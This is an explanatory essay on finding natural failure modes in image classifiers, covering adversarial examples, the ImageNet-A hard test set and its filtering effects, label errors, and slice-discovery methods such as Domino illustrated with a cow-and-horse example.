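# Finding natural failure modes in vision models by searching test sets and describable image changes

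## What a natural failure is and where one can look for it

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label, such as "envelope" or "lemon", from a fixed list, usually with a score for every label on the list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled photographs by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the recorded ones. Much of the research on how classifiers fail uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

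Engineers usually measure a classifier on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these images that it labels correctly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports an accuracy of 76% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50, a widely used network design. That figure is an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the other 24% of the images have anything in common. Errors concentrated on photographs taken at night, for example, would make the classifier unreliable at night, which is a more serious problem than the same number of errors scattered at random.

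Researchers use the word feature for any property of an image that can influence the label. Some features are easy to name, such as fur or a snowy background, while others are patterns of pixels with no everyday name.

### A single error and a failure mode

A failure mode is a kind of input that a person can describe and on which a model errs much more often than it does overall. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and one of its 100 errors is a picture of an empty garden feeder that it labels "hummingbird". That error might come from blur or an odd shadow in the photograph, so nobody could predict from it how the classifier will label the next feeder. But if the test set has 50 photographs of empty feeders and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, its accuracy is 40% on the feeders and about 93% on everything else, so empty feeders are a failure mode. These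 numbers are invented, but *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers do heavily associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels.

How much more often is "much more often"? Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, give a condition. They call a group of examples that share an attribute a slice, and they count a model as underperforming on a slice $S$ when

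accuracy on $S$ < accuracy outside $S$ − ε.

The margin ε depends on the application, and they set it at 10 percentage points in their tests with trained models. The invented feeder example has a gap of more than 50 points, well above that margin.

Their leading example comes from medicine. Networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays based their predictions on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The networks therefore often err on patients who have no drain, including those with an untreated collapsed lung, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Eyuboglu and colleagues also ask that a slice be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can understand. This matters in practice because a hospital can collect more X-rays of patients without chest drains, but it can do little with 200 misread X-rays that have no apparent connection.

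### Adversarial examples

The best-known errors of image classifiers are adversarial examples, which are not natural failures. On the usual account, an attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that the literature has no consistent definition of the term. They adopt a broad one from Ian Goodfellow and co-authors, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition requires neither a small change nor an original photograph.

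Most work nevertheless required the altered image to look like the original, and used a limit on the numerical difference between their pixels as a proxy for this. Engstrom and colleagues note that two images with nearly equal pixels do look alike, but that a slightly rotated photograph also looks much like the original even though its pixels can differ a great deal. They add that the finely tuned alterations in most of this work are contrived and unlikely to occur without an attacker. A natural failure is one that can occur in the world without an attacker.

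### The four parts of a search

Anyone looking for failures has to decide which images the method can examine (its search space), what quantity to maximize, how to search that space, and how to check that a finding is genuine.

In test-set mining, the search space is the test set and the quantity measured is the model's error. The search consists of running the model on every image. A person then looks at the misclassified images to check that their recorded labels are right.

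The experiments of Engstrom and colleagues show the parts more fully. Their search space is a perturbation family, a set of image changes indexed by a few parameters. They rotate a photograph $x$ by an angle θ of at most 30 degrees and shift it by (δu, δv), at most roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The quantity is the loss $L$, a number that rises as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label $y$. So for each photograph they look for

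$$\max_{\delta u,\, \delta v,\, \theta} L\big(T(x;\, \delta u, \delta v, \theta),\, y\big),$$

where $T$ is the operation that rotates and shifts the image. They go through the space in three different ways. A grid search tries 5 shifts along each axis and 31 angles, which makes 775 versions of every photograph. A cheaper method draws a handful of random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Both of these are zeroth-order searches, that is, they use only the model's outputs. The remaining method needs access to the model's internals. It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of angle or shift raises the loss fastest, takes a step that way and repeats. Whichever search they use, the result is a worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs that the model still labels correctly under every change tried. As a check, they keep the changes small enough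 that the pictures still look alike, and they repeat the tests on photographs with a wide border, so that a rotation cannot push part of the object out of the frame.

It helps to keep the parts separate because each can go wrong by itself. On ImageNet, the gradient search reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 63%, while the grid search reduced it to 31% over the same range of rotations and shifts. Someone who ran only the gradient search would have thought the network about twice as robust as it was.

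A poor check can also cause the opposite error, crediting the search with "failures" on images that people could not label either. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) used a simple rule to prevent this in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. For each of 22 kinds of image manipulation, they ran a grid search for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one strong classifier. They then looked at 50 example images. If more than 2 had become unrecognisable, they switched to milder settings and looked again.

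### Two routes to natural failures

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) divides earlier work on natural failures into two approaches. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeats the division almost word for word.

One approach is to analyse the examples in a test set that a network gets wrong. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues, Eyuboglu and colleagues, and *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) by Jain, Lawrence and colleagues as examples of this approach. They object that it limits the search to a fixed dataset and "cannot be used for discovering adversarial combinations of features".

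The other approach is to search over a set of image changes that are easy to describe. They cite three examples: *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), which gave pictures of objects the surface texture of other things; *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), which renders 3D models of objects in scenes the user chooses; and the 22 manipulations of Stimberg and colleagues. They object that this approach "requires" a zeroth-order search over a fixed set of modifications.

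The objection about fixed datasets is true almost by definition. As the 2023 paper points out, a method that works from a dataset can describe a model's behaviour only on features that the dataset contains, while many failures in deployment come from features it lacks. Combinations of features make this worse. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set, has 50,000 images, but its 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. Even if every image showed a different pair of objects, the set would cover about a tenth of the pairs, with one image for each pair covered.

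A fixed dataset can still be large. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their candidate images from public photograph sites because the original ImageNet test set had too few hard ones. The objection is sound for combinations that no image in the dataset shows, but "cannot" seems too strong for combinations that the dataset does contain. X-rays of untreated patients, for example, show a collapsed lung without a drain, and this is exactly the sort of group that Eyuboglu and colleagues want a program to find.

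For the other approach, Casper and colleagues' word "requires" is too strong, since Engstrom and colleagues ran a gradient search over rotations and shifts. That search did much worse than the grid, so Casper and colleagues have a point about what works in that family, though not about what is possible. Their complaint about a fixed set of modifications looks more serious. A user of 3DB can add new kinds of change to the ones the software offers, but has to think of each one first, and even a very good search can't find a failure that depends on something nobody thought to vary.

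Both statements of the division come from reviews of earlier work that introduce the authors' own proposal, an automated way to find copy/paste attacks. These attacks insert one natural image into another to cause a particular misclassification, and earlier researchers had designed theirs by hand. Such reviews probably emphasize the gaps that the new method fills. The division is still useful, but the authors do not present it as complete.

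### Four senses of "natural"

Researchers on both routes call the failures they find natural, without always meaning the same thing by it.

In the strictest sense, a natural image is an unmodified photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word this way for their natural adversarial examples, which are real photographs they selected because a given model misclassifies them. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) distinguishes these from ordinary adversarial examples on the grounds that the "perturbation" is part of the scene itself and was not added by an adversary.

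In a looser sense, an image is natural if it is physically possible, meaning that some arrangement of objects, light and camera could have produced it. The scene must contain the labelled object itself, because otherwise any image would qualify, since one could print it and photograph the print.

People who deploy a model usually care more about which inputs are likely in use. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers against attack, defines a naturally occurring example as one whose probability for the given task is not negligible. What counts as likely depends on the task and the data. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observe that many ImageNet photographs are old, low in resolution and unevenly lit, so a picture with these faults fits the dataset well even if it would look odd to a viewer today.

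Some authors count a changed image as natural enough if people still give it the same label. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) allows any change to an image, however large, provided that a person gives both versions the same label and the classifier does not.

Requiring that people still recognise the object in a changed image is a weaker demand than requiring that they not notice the change. Fazlija and colleagues treat these as separate conditions. The first is that most people choose the same label before and after the change. The second is that people's average rating of how modified the image looks differs from their rating of originals by no more than a small tolerance, set at 0.2 in the study. They tested six published attacks on 346 participants. Three of the attacks recolour images, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six failed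 the second condition. Whether that matters depends on the situation. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. His viewers have to be able to follow the fight, and they will put up with strange cropping to do so.

Older papers disagree about whether natural errors are adversarial examples. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), a "natural adversarial image" is a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct, which is a narrower idea than the later one. *MagNet* excludes ordinary misclassified images, partly because people would have to collect and label a great many photographs to find them. Hendrycks and colleagues later had graduate students do roughly that over several months. Hosseini and Poovendran count ordinary misclassified images as adversarial examples with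 a perturbation of zero. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) also includes them, since its definition covers every realistic-looking image on which the classifier and human judges disagree. Which sense of "natural" an author has in mind matters much more than who is right about the word "adversarial", as a few awkward images show.

### Five hard cases

The entries below are judgements rather than measurements, and a reader may want to quarrel with some of them.

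| Image | Unmodified? | Physically possible? | Likely in use? | Do people give the recorded label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph rotated 30 degrees, with black corners | No | The tilt is, the corners are not | The tilt is, the corners seldom | Yes |
| Lemon with its hue shifted to green | No | Depends on the rest of the scene | Seldom | Doubtful |
| Rendered mug | No | Depends on where it stands | Depends on where it stands | Yes |
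| Cat pasted onto an envelope | No, though both parts are | As a scene, no | Seldom | Probably, but the cat competes |
| Clear photograph with a wrong label | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Holding a camera at a slant produces the tilt in the first row, and Engstrom and colleagues argue that rotations and shifts are quite likely to occur in vision applications. The black corners come from the software, which fills the space that the rotation leaves empty, and Hosseini and Poovendran object that they may make rotated images look unnatural. Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the space by mirroring the picture at its edges, and found that networks trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy on the other. So when a network errs on a rotated photograph, part of the cause may be the filling, which does not exist in the real world.

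The lemon example has a different problem, because changing the colour may change the correct label. Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue of every pixel by the same amount and leave the brightness alone, reasoning that people name objects by shape more than by colour. That seems fair for the ten classes they tested, which are all animals or vehicles. But shifting a lemon's hue by one sixth of the colour wheel turns it from yellow to green, and many people would call the result a lime. If the classifier also answers "lime", it has not clearly made a mistake. Whether the image is physically possible is a separate question. Unripe lemons are green, so the fruit alone could pass, but the same shift would turn a blue sky behind it violet.

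The images of the rendered mug were generated from scratch, not by modifying a photograph. A renderer can put the mug on a kitchen table, which is both possible and likely, or in mid-air over a pond, and people will recognise it in either place. The network that Leclerc and colleagues examined correctly labelled only 13.4% of the mug's renderings on a plain white background, compared with 42.0% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. This is only one mug, and its shape may explain the gap, but the result suggests that an image can look ordinary to a person and still be unusual for the model.

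The cat on the envelope comes from the 2022 paper by Casper and colleagues, whose network outputs "carton" when they paste pictures of cats onto pictures of envelopes. The composite is not a natural image, although both source pictures are, because a real cat lying on an envelope would not appear as a square cut-out with some of its own background. The composite also shows two objects, so it could have more than one correct label. Fazlija and colleagues exclude images with several valid labels from their definition, since an attacker could otherwise claim success for moving a model from one right answer to another. "Carton" is still an error here because it is wrong for both the cat and the envelope.

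In the last row, the image is fine but the label is wrong. For example, if an annotator labelled a sharp photograph of a lemon "orange", a classifier that correctly predicts "lemon" is marked wrong. Wrong labels can also cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common types of slice on which models underperform: those with rare kinds of image, those with misleading correlations, and those with an unusually high rate of label errors. A search that looks only for disagreement with the recorded labels will return clusters of wrong labels along with the genuine failure modes.

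An unmodified photograph always shows something physically possible, but this is the only case in which one of the four senses of "natural" guarantees another. Such a photograph may still be so unusual that no user will ever submit it. Conversely, heavily modified images are likely in use for a system that moderates an online platform. Stimberg and colleagues report that every day, and on a large scale, people distort forbidden images and overlay them with other pictures to try to get them past such platforms' filters.

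A searcher who changes images, even in describable ways, gives up the strictest sense of "natural" and has to argue case by case that the results are natural in the other senses. Searching existing photographs preserves the strictest sense and ensures physical possibility, but people still need to confirm the labels, and some images remain in doubt even after they do. Hendrycks and colleagues reviewed every photograph in their collection of natural adversarial examples by hand, yet they put their own graduate students' accuracy on it at approximately 90%.

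## Collecting the images a model gets wrong

The best-known collection of photographs that a model gets wrong is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019 and described in a revised paper at CVPR in 2021. It has 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They built it by adversarial filtration, which means deleting every image that a chosen model classifies correctly. Natural language processing researchers had used the technique before, but mainly to remove the easiest examples from a dataset, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used it to keep only the hardest.

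### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

They began by choosing 200 classes among which any confusion would be egregious, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, as opposed to a more forgivable error like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house", and classes whose members have changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod".

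They then downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a site where users post and label pictures of wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and used the users' tags as provisional labels. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network labeled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a score above 15%. The networks confused some pairs of classes, such as Persian cat and lynx, far more often than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion. Finally, people picked from the remaining photographs ones that were clear, had the right label and showed only one of the classes.

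Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and people picked 80. They say they could have picked hundreds more with more time, so the final count depends on how long people were willing to look and doesn't measure how often the networks fail on dragonflies.

The limit of 15 keeps the test varied, but it makes failure modes harder to find. A confusion that occurs hundreds of times is one of the best signs of a failure mode, and the limit removes most of that evidence.

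### Other networks fail on the same photographs

Photographs that one network gets wrong are worth collecting because other networks get most of them wrong too. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the filtering, classifies 2.16% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on regular ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, about the same as DenseNet-121. If the filter had mainly caught quirks of the ResNet-50 design, the new ResNet-50 should have done clearly worse than DenseNet-121. Larger and newer designs did better. A ResNet-152 reached 6.05%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a design without the convolutions that ResNets rely on), reached 28.2%.

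The usual remedies helped little. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately attacked images, lowered the ResNet-50's score to 1.68%. CutMix, which pastes regions of training images into one another, raised it to 7.3%, and about ten times as much labelled training data raised it to 11.41%. Even after training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, the network got less than 2% of the remaining photographs right. If the errors fell into a few failure modes, the network should have learned something about them from those 6,000 examples. The limit on repeated confusions may partly explain this result, since it spreads the collection over as many kinds of error as possible.

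### What filtering does to the scores

Accuracy on a filtered set is easy to misread. Suppose three networks, A, B and C, classify 10,000 photographs. A and B each get 1,000 wrong, including 600 that both get wrong. C is weaker and gets 2,000 wrong, including 700 that A also gets wrong. A researcher then filters against A, keeping only the 1,000 photographs that A got wrong.

| Network | Accuracy on all 10,000 photographs | Accuracy on A's 1,000 errors |
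| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 30% |

A fails on 10% of the photographs but on every image in the filtered set. There it ranks below both B, which is equally accurate on the full set, and C, which makes twice as many errors on the full set. If the researcher had filtered against B instead, B would have scored 0% and A 40%.

In general, another network's accuracy on the filtered set is

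$$1 - P(\text{it errs} \mid \text{A errs}),$$

which depends on how far its errors overlap with A's as well as on how many it makes. If B's errors had nothing to do with A's, B would get only 10% of the 1,000 photographs wrong and score 90%. By the same reasoning DenseNet-121 should have scored somewhere near 90% on ImageNet-A, assuming that the downloaded photographs were about as hard as ImageNet's. It scored 2.16%, so the overlap is nearly complete and the shared weakness is real. But the figure says nothing about how often DenseNet-121 errs on dragonflies in general, because the filter had already thrown out 89% of the dragonflies.

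The reversal in the table also happens with real models. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) filtered existing image collections using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the internet. They zoomed into or out of each image in 324 ways and kept the image only if CLIP got all 324 versions wrong. On the resulting set, CLIP scores 1.86% and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 7.34%. This doesn't make AlexNet the better classifier, since CLIP scores 75.03% on ImageNet itself and AlexNet scores 56.16%.

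That case is obvious because the comparison includes the filtering model. It is harder to tell how much another model gains just from being unlike the filter. Taesiri and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, that have the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scores 9.64% and the ResNet-50 scores 0.21%. The transformer leads by only 4 points on a set of sketches, and it trails by 5 on ObjectNet, whose makers controlled the backgrounds and viewpoints instead of filtering against a model. Hendrycks and colleagues take the higher ImageNet-A scores of newer designs as a sign that better architecture brings robustness. That may be right, but some of DeiT-base's 28.2% could simply come from making different mistakes than a ResNet-50 does.

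### Why the networks fail on ImageNet-A

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues identified several causes of the errors. Networks apply a visual pattern too broadly, labelling thin radiating lines "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) or digital clocks "calculator", for example. They rely too heavily on colour and texture. They also associate a class with its usual surroundings, so wood can lead them to predict a nail, and leafy branches a capuchin monkey. In one series of frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label switched between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

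These impressions come from a set that contains only images the networks got wrong. Showing that leafy branches are a failure mode for photographs of birds, for example, would also require the photographs of birds on leafy branches that the networks label correctly, which the filter had removed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, attributed more of the errors to backgrounds and tested this by changing the images. They had noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, the scenes are cluttered, and the settings can be strange, such as a stingray on a shore or in the air. For 100 randomly chosen photographs, they made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced a network's label. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, those areas did not overlap the object.

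Ten volunteers then drew boxes around the objects so that the photographs could be cropped to them. Cropping raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNets, from 5.85% to 34.80%, and that of the strongest network in the test, a version of EfficientNet-B7, from 44.73% to 59.63%. The ResNet-50 went from 0% to 25.17%, but this is weaker evidence, because the filter had forced its accuracy to 0% and changing the photographs could only raise it.

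Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object when the crop is scaled to fill the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 the crops at roughly their original scale, and it scored 16.94%. By this estimate, about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found a much smaller effect with a different test. A ResNet-50 improved by only 2.8% on a version of ImageNet-A that shows just the foreground objects. The method may account for some of the difference, because an object with nothing around it is an unusual image for a network, while a rectangular crop still looks like a photograph.

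The position of the object matters too. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre of every ImageNet-A photograph raises ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69%. A network could therefore score much higher by concentrating on the centre of the picture, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

Backgrounds explain only part of the errors. Li and colleagues made another set of 3,286 looser crops, which keep enough background for the object to fill about as much of the picture as in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They left out objects that a ResNet-50 could recognise once cropped. They then tested 600 of the images on two people, chosen from four recruits because they could label at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. These two scored 79.5% and 76.7%, while the best network scored 49.57% on the full set. Because the backgrounds in this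 set are of ordinary size, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the objects themselves, which may, for example, be partly hidden or seen from odd angles.

A small object in a cluttered scene is therefore a plausible failure mode for the networks of that period. The evidence for it is better than for the causes suggested by browsing, because Li and colleagues changed the suspected cause and accuracy changed with it. They did not measure how often such scenes occur, or how often networks label them correctly outside the filtered set.

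### Apparent errors that are not errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined how often the recorded label is wrong when a strong model's answer differs from it. They reviewed every apparent mistake that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 of ImageNet's validation images. Earlier researchers had already recorded all the labels they considered acceptable for each of these images, so the easy cases of a second valid answer were not counted as mistakes. That left 676 apparent mistakes.

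Five reviewers judged the model's apparent mistakes using a labelling guide, other images from the same class and sometimes a web search. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model called a bagel.

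Of the 676 apparent errors, 298 (about 44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was valid, the case was unclear, or the recorded label was wrong or problematic. That left 378 mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The proportion does not seem specific to one model or set of images. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the answer was correct or the label problematic in 92 of the 198 new answers they reviewed from a second, slightly more accurate model, and in 47 of 100 apparent errors on a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs.

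Anyone who collected this model's errors without checking them would have gathered almost as many false failures as real ones. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the real errors disappear while the wrong labels stay in the test set. If 2% of the labels are wrong, they account for at most a twelfth of the errors when a model's apparent error rate is 24%, but could account for half when it is 4%.

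The reviewers rated 155 of the 378 real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Only 13.8% looked like the background errors that are common in ImageNet-A, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The models and the classes both differed from those used for ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided classes that are easy to confuse, so other kinds of error were bound to make up a larger share of ImageNet-A.

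Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their review could miss failures, because they checked only images on which a model disagreed with the accepted labels. A review of this kind can remove false failures, but it misses images where the label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer. Those images still count as successes.

Keeping only the images a model gets wrong increases the share of wrong labels, because a good model seldom agrees with a wrong label and so nearly all the mislabelled images are kept. If 1% of the labels in a collection are wrong and the filter keeps 10% of the images, up to a tenth of those it keeps may be mislabelled. Manual review seems to have removed most of these errors from ImageNet-A. When Li and colleagues had its 7,500 photographs cropped, they dropped only 127, including an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it and a "lynx" picture that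 also shows chairs. Taesiri and colleagues found more problems in ImageNet-Hard. They removed almost 3,000 of the initial 13,925 images because the images were unusable, the labels were doubtful or the classes overlapped, and they estimate that 14.7% of the labels in the remaining 10,980 are still wrong.

### Later hard sets and current scores

Vasudevan and colleagues used their review to build a small hard set, ImageNet-M. It has 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. They reviewed every answer and chose four models with different training to weaken the selection effect, but the effect is still easy to see. The transformer whose errors they started from got none of the 68 right, while most older networks, going back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25. The best of the models that had no part in the selection got 42. Vasudevan and colleagues warn that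 the set may be easy for future models because of how they chose the images.

ImageNet-Hard was harder for the models of its time. The best score in the 2023 paper was 39.00%, from a large EfficientNet that reaches 88.40% on ImageNet. Because 14.7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 85%. The set's sources also include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs with artificial fog or noise, so not all of its images are natural.

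Models have long been able to score well on ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that a larger network trained on far more data had scored 83.7%, not far below the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. CLIP scored 71.28% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues without training on ImageNet's labels. It scored 97.16% when they counted a photograph as correct if CLIP got it right in any of 36 zoomed versions, compared with 18% for guessing.

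The strongest results of 2025 come from image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by training a simple classifier on top of each. On ImageNet-A, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, which both learned from images paired with text, beat ViT-22B, the strongest model trained on labelled images. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored slightly below Perception Encoder and above SigLIP 2. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average of 86.6% over a group of ImageNet robustness tests without training on ImageNet's labels, though results on individual tests may be higher or lower. Work on natural adversarial examples now covers more than classification. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests models that combine images and text on classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures, and concludes that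 their image encoders still need more general methods for improving robustness.

A low score on a hard test set is still informative when other models have nearly solved it. If a small network being considered for a phone gets 5% on ImageNet-A, it has weaknesses that other models have overcome, and the photographs it gets wrong show what they look like.

A high score is less informative, because it shows only that a model can handle photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong in 2019. Nobody chose those photographs to expose the new model's own weaknesses. CLIP scores 71.28% on ImageNet-A, yet Taesiri and colleagues collected thousands of images that it gets wrong at every zoom. The model may also have seen the test images during training. ImageNet-A's photographs come from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that training data from the internet may come from the same sources.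 Finding out what a current model gets wrong requires running the filter again against that model, preferably on photographs taken after its training data was collected.

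## Grouping errors into failure modes

A filter run against a current model returns misclassified photographs but doesn't identify what they have in common. Finding the pattern by eye is slow, and people tend to find the one they expected. Slice discovery methods automate this work. They take a model and a labelled dataset, including the images the model gets right, which a filter would discard. They search for slices on which the model underperforms, without being told which properties to look for.

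### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues stated the task formally. They write $X$ for an image, $Y$ for its recorded label and $h_\theta$ for the classifier, where θ stands for the network's internal numbers. For each slice $j$, the variable $S^{(j)}$ is 1 if the image belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. In this notation, their condition for underperforming by a margin ε becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_\theta(X), Y) \mid S^{(j)}=1\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_\theta(X), Y) \mid S^{(j)}=0\big] - \epsilon.$$

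Here ℓ scores a single prediction, with higher values for better predictions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the images inside or outside the slice. If ℓ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, both averages are accuracies.

The method receives $h_\theta$ and $n$ labelled images, but not the values of $S^{(j)}$. It has to return a set of slicing functions $\psi$, each of which takes an image with its label and answers 1 (in the group) or 0 (not in it). The method succeeds if, for every true slice $u$, at least one returned function $v$ satisfies

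$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta.$$

In words, more than a share β of the images the function picks must belong to the true slice. The condition sets no minimum for how much of the slice the function must find. If a model fails on 500 night photographs, a function that picks ten of them and nothing else passes. Those ten are enough for an engineer to recognise the pattern, but not to know how many images it affects.

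### Ten photographs of cows and horses

To compare the methods, suppose that a classifier has only two labels, "cow" and "horse", and that its training photographs showed cows mostly in fields and horses often on beaches. An engineer tests it on ten photographs.

| Photograph | Animal | Place | Light | Classifier's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cow | Field | Day | Cow |
| 2 | Cow | Field | Day | Cow |
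| 3 | Cow | Field | Night | Cow |
| 4 | Cow | Beach | Day | Horse |
| 5 | Cow | Beach | Day | Horse |
| 6 | Cow | Beach | Night | Horse |
| 7 | Horse | Field | Day | Horse |
| 8 | Horse | Beach | Day | Horse |
| 9 | Horse | Beach | Night | Horse |
| 10 | Horse | Field | Night | Cow |

The classifier gets six of the ten right. It misclassifies all three cows on beaches and one horse in a field at night. A person can see this in the table, but a slice discovery method starts from the pixels and has no columns for place and light.

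### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Domino, a method proposed by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. It uses joint image-text embeddings, which place images and phrases in the same space. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs to put each image near its matching text. A photo of a beach therefore lies near the words "a photo of a beach", and Domino later uses this closeness to name groups.

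A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and none of them has a simple meaning. For the ten photographs, suppose it has just two. The first is 1 for a beach and 0 for a field, and the second is 1 for night and 0 for day, so photograph 6 is at (1, 1). Clustering on these numbers alone could put all five beach photographs together. The classifier gets only two of those five right, so its accuracy on the group is low, but the group mixes the cows it misclassifies with horses it classifies correctly.

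Domino's second step avoids this by clustering on the embedding, the recorded label and the classifier's prediction together. It fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own bell-shaped spread of embeddings $z$, its own proportions of recorded labels $y$ and its own proportions of predictions $\hat{y}$. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximize

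$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S^{(j)}=1)\, P(z_i \mid S^{(j)}=1)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S^{(j)}=1)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S^{(j)}=1)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The procedure alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and re-estimating the groups from their likely members. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Raising it favours groups with a consistent error over groups of images that look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. They report that the simpler method of appending each image's loss to its embedding often fails, probably because one extra number has little effect among so many.

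With the labels and predictions included, photographs 4, 5 and 6 (cows classified as horses) separate from 8 and 9 (horses classified as horses). Domino fits 25 groups, some of which contain mostly correct predictions, and returns those whose proportions of labels and predictions differ most. This rule would miss a group that was half cows classified as horses and half horses classified as cows. Its labels and predictions would both be half cow and half horse, so it would score zero although every prediction in it was wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each one from images that share a label and share a prediction.

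In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. The beach cows average (1, 1/3) and all six cows average (1/2, 1/3), which leaves (1/2, 0). Domino then multiplies this difference, number by number, by the embedding of each phrase on a list and adds up the products. "Beach", at (1, 0), scores 1/2, and "night", at (0, 1), scores 0, so the caption is "beach". Without the subtraction, the best match might be "cow". For ImageNet, the list was the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of". If the right word isn't on the list, Domino returns the closest match from the list.

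### Testing Domino on planted failures

Ordinary datasets do not record which slices a model fails on, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a network trained on it and at least one planted slice. They planted slices by making a subclass rare (1% to 10% of its class), making a label correlate with another attribute (with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8) or giving 1% to 30% of a subclass wrong labels. They kept a case only if the network underperformed on the slice by their 10-point margin. 984 cases use photographs of faces or ImageNet objects, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity.

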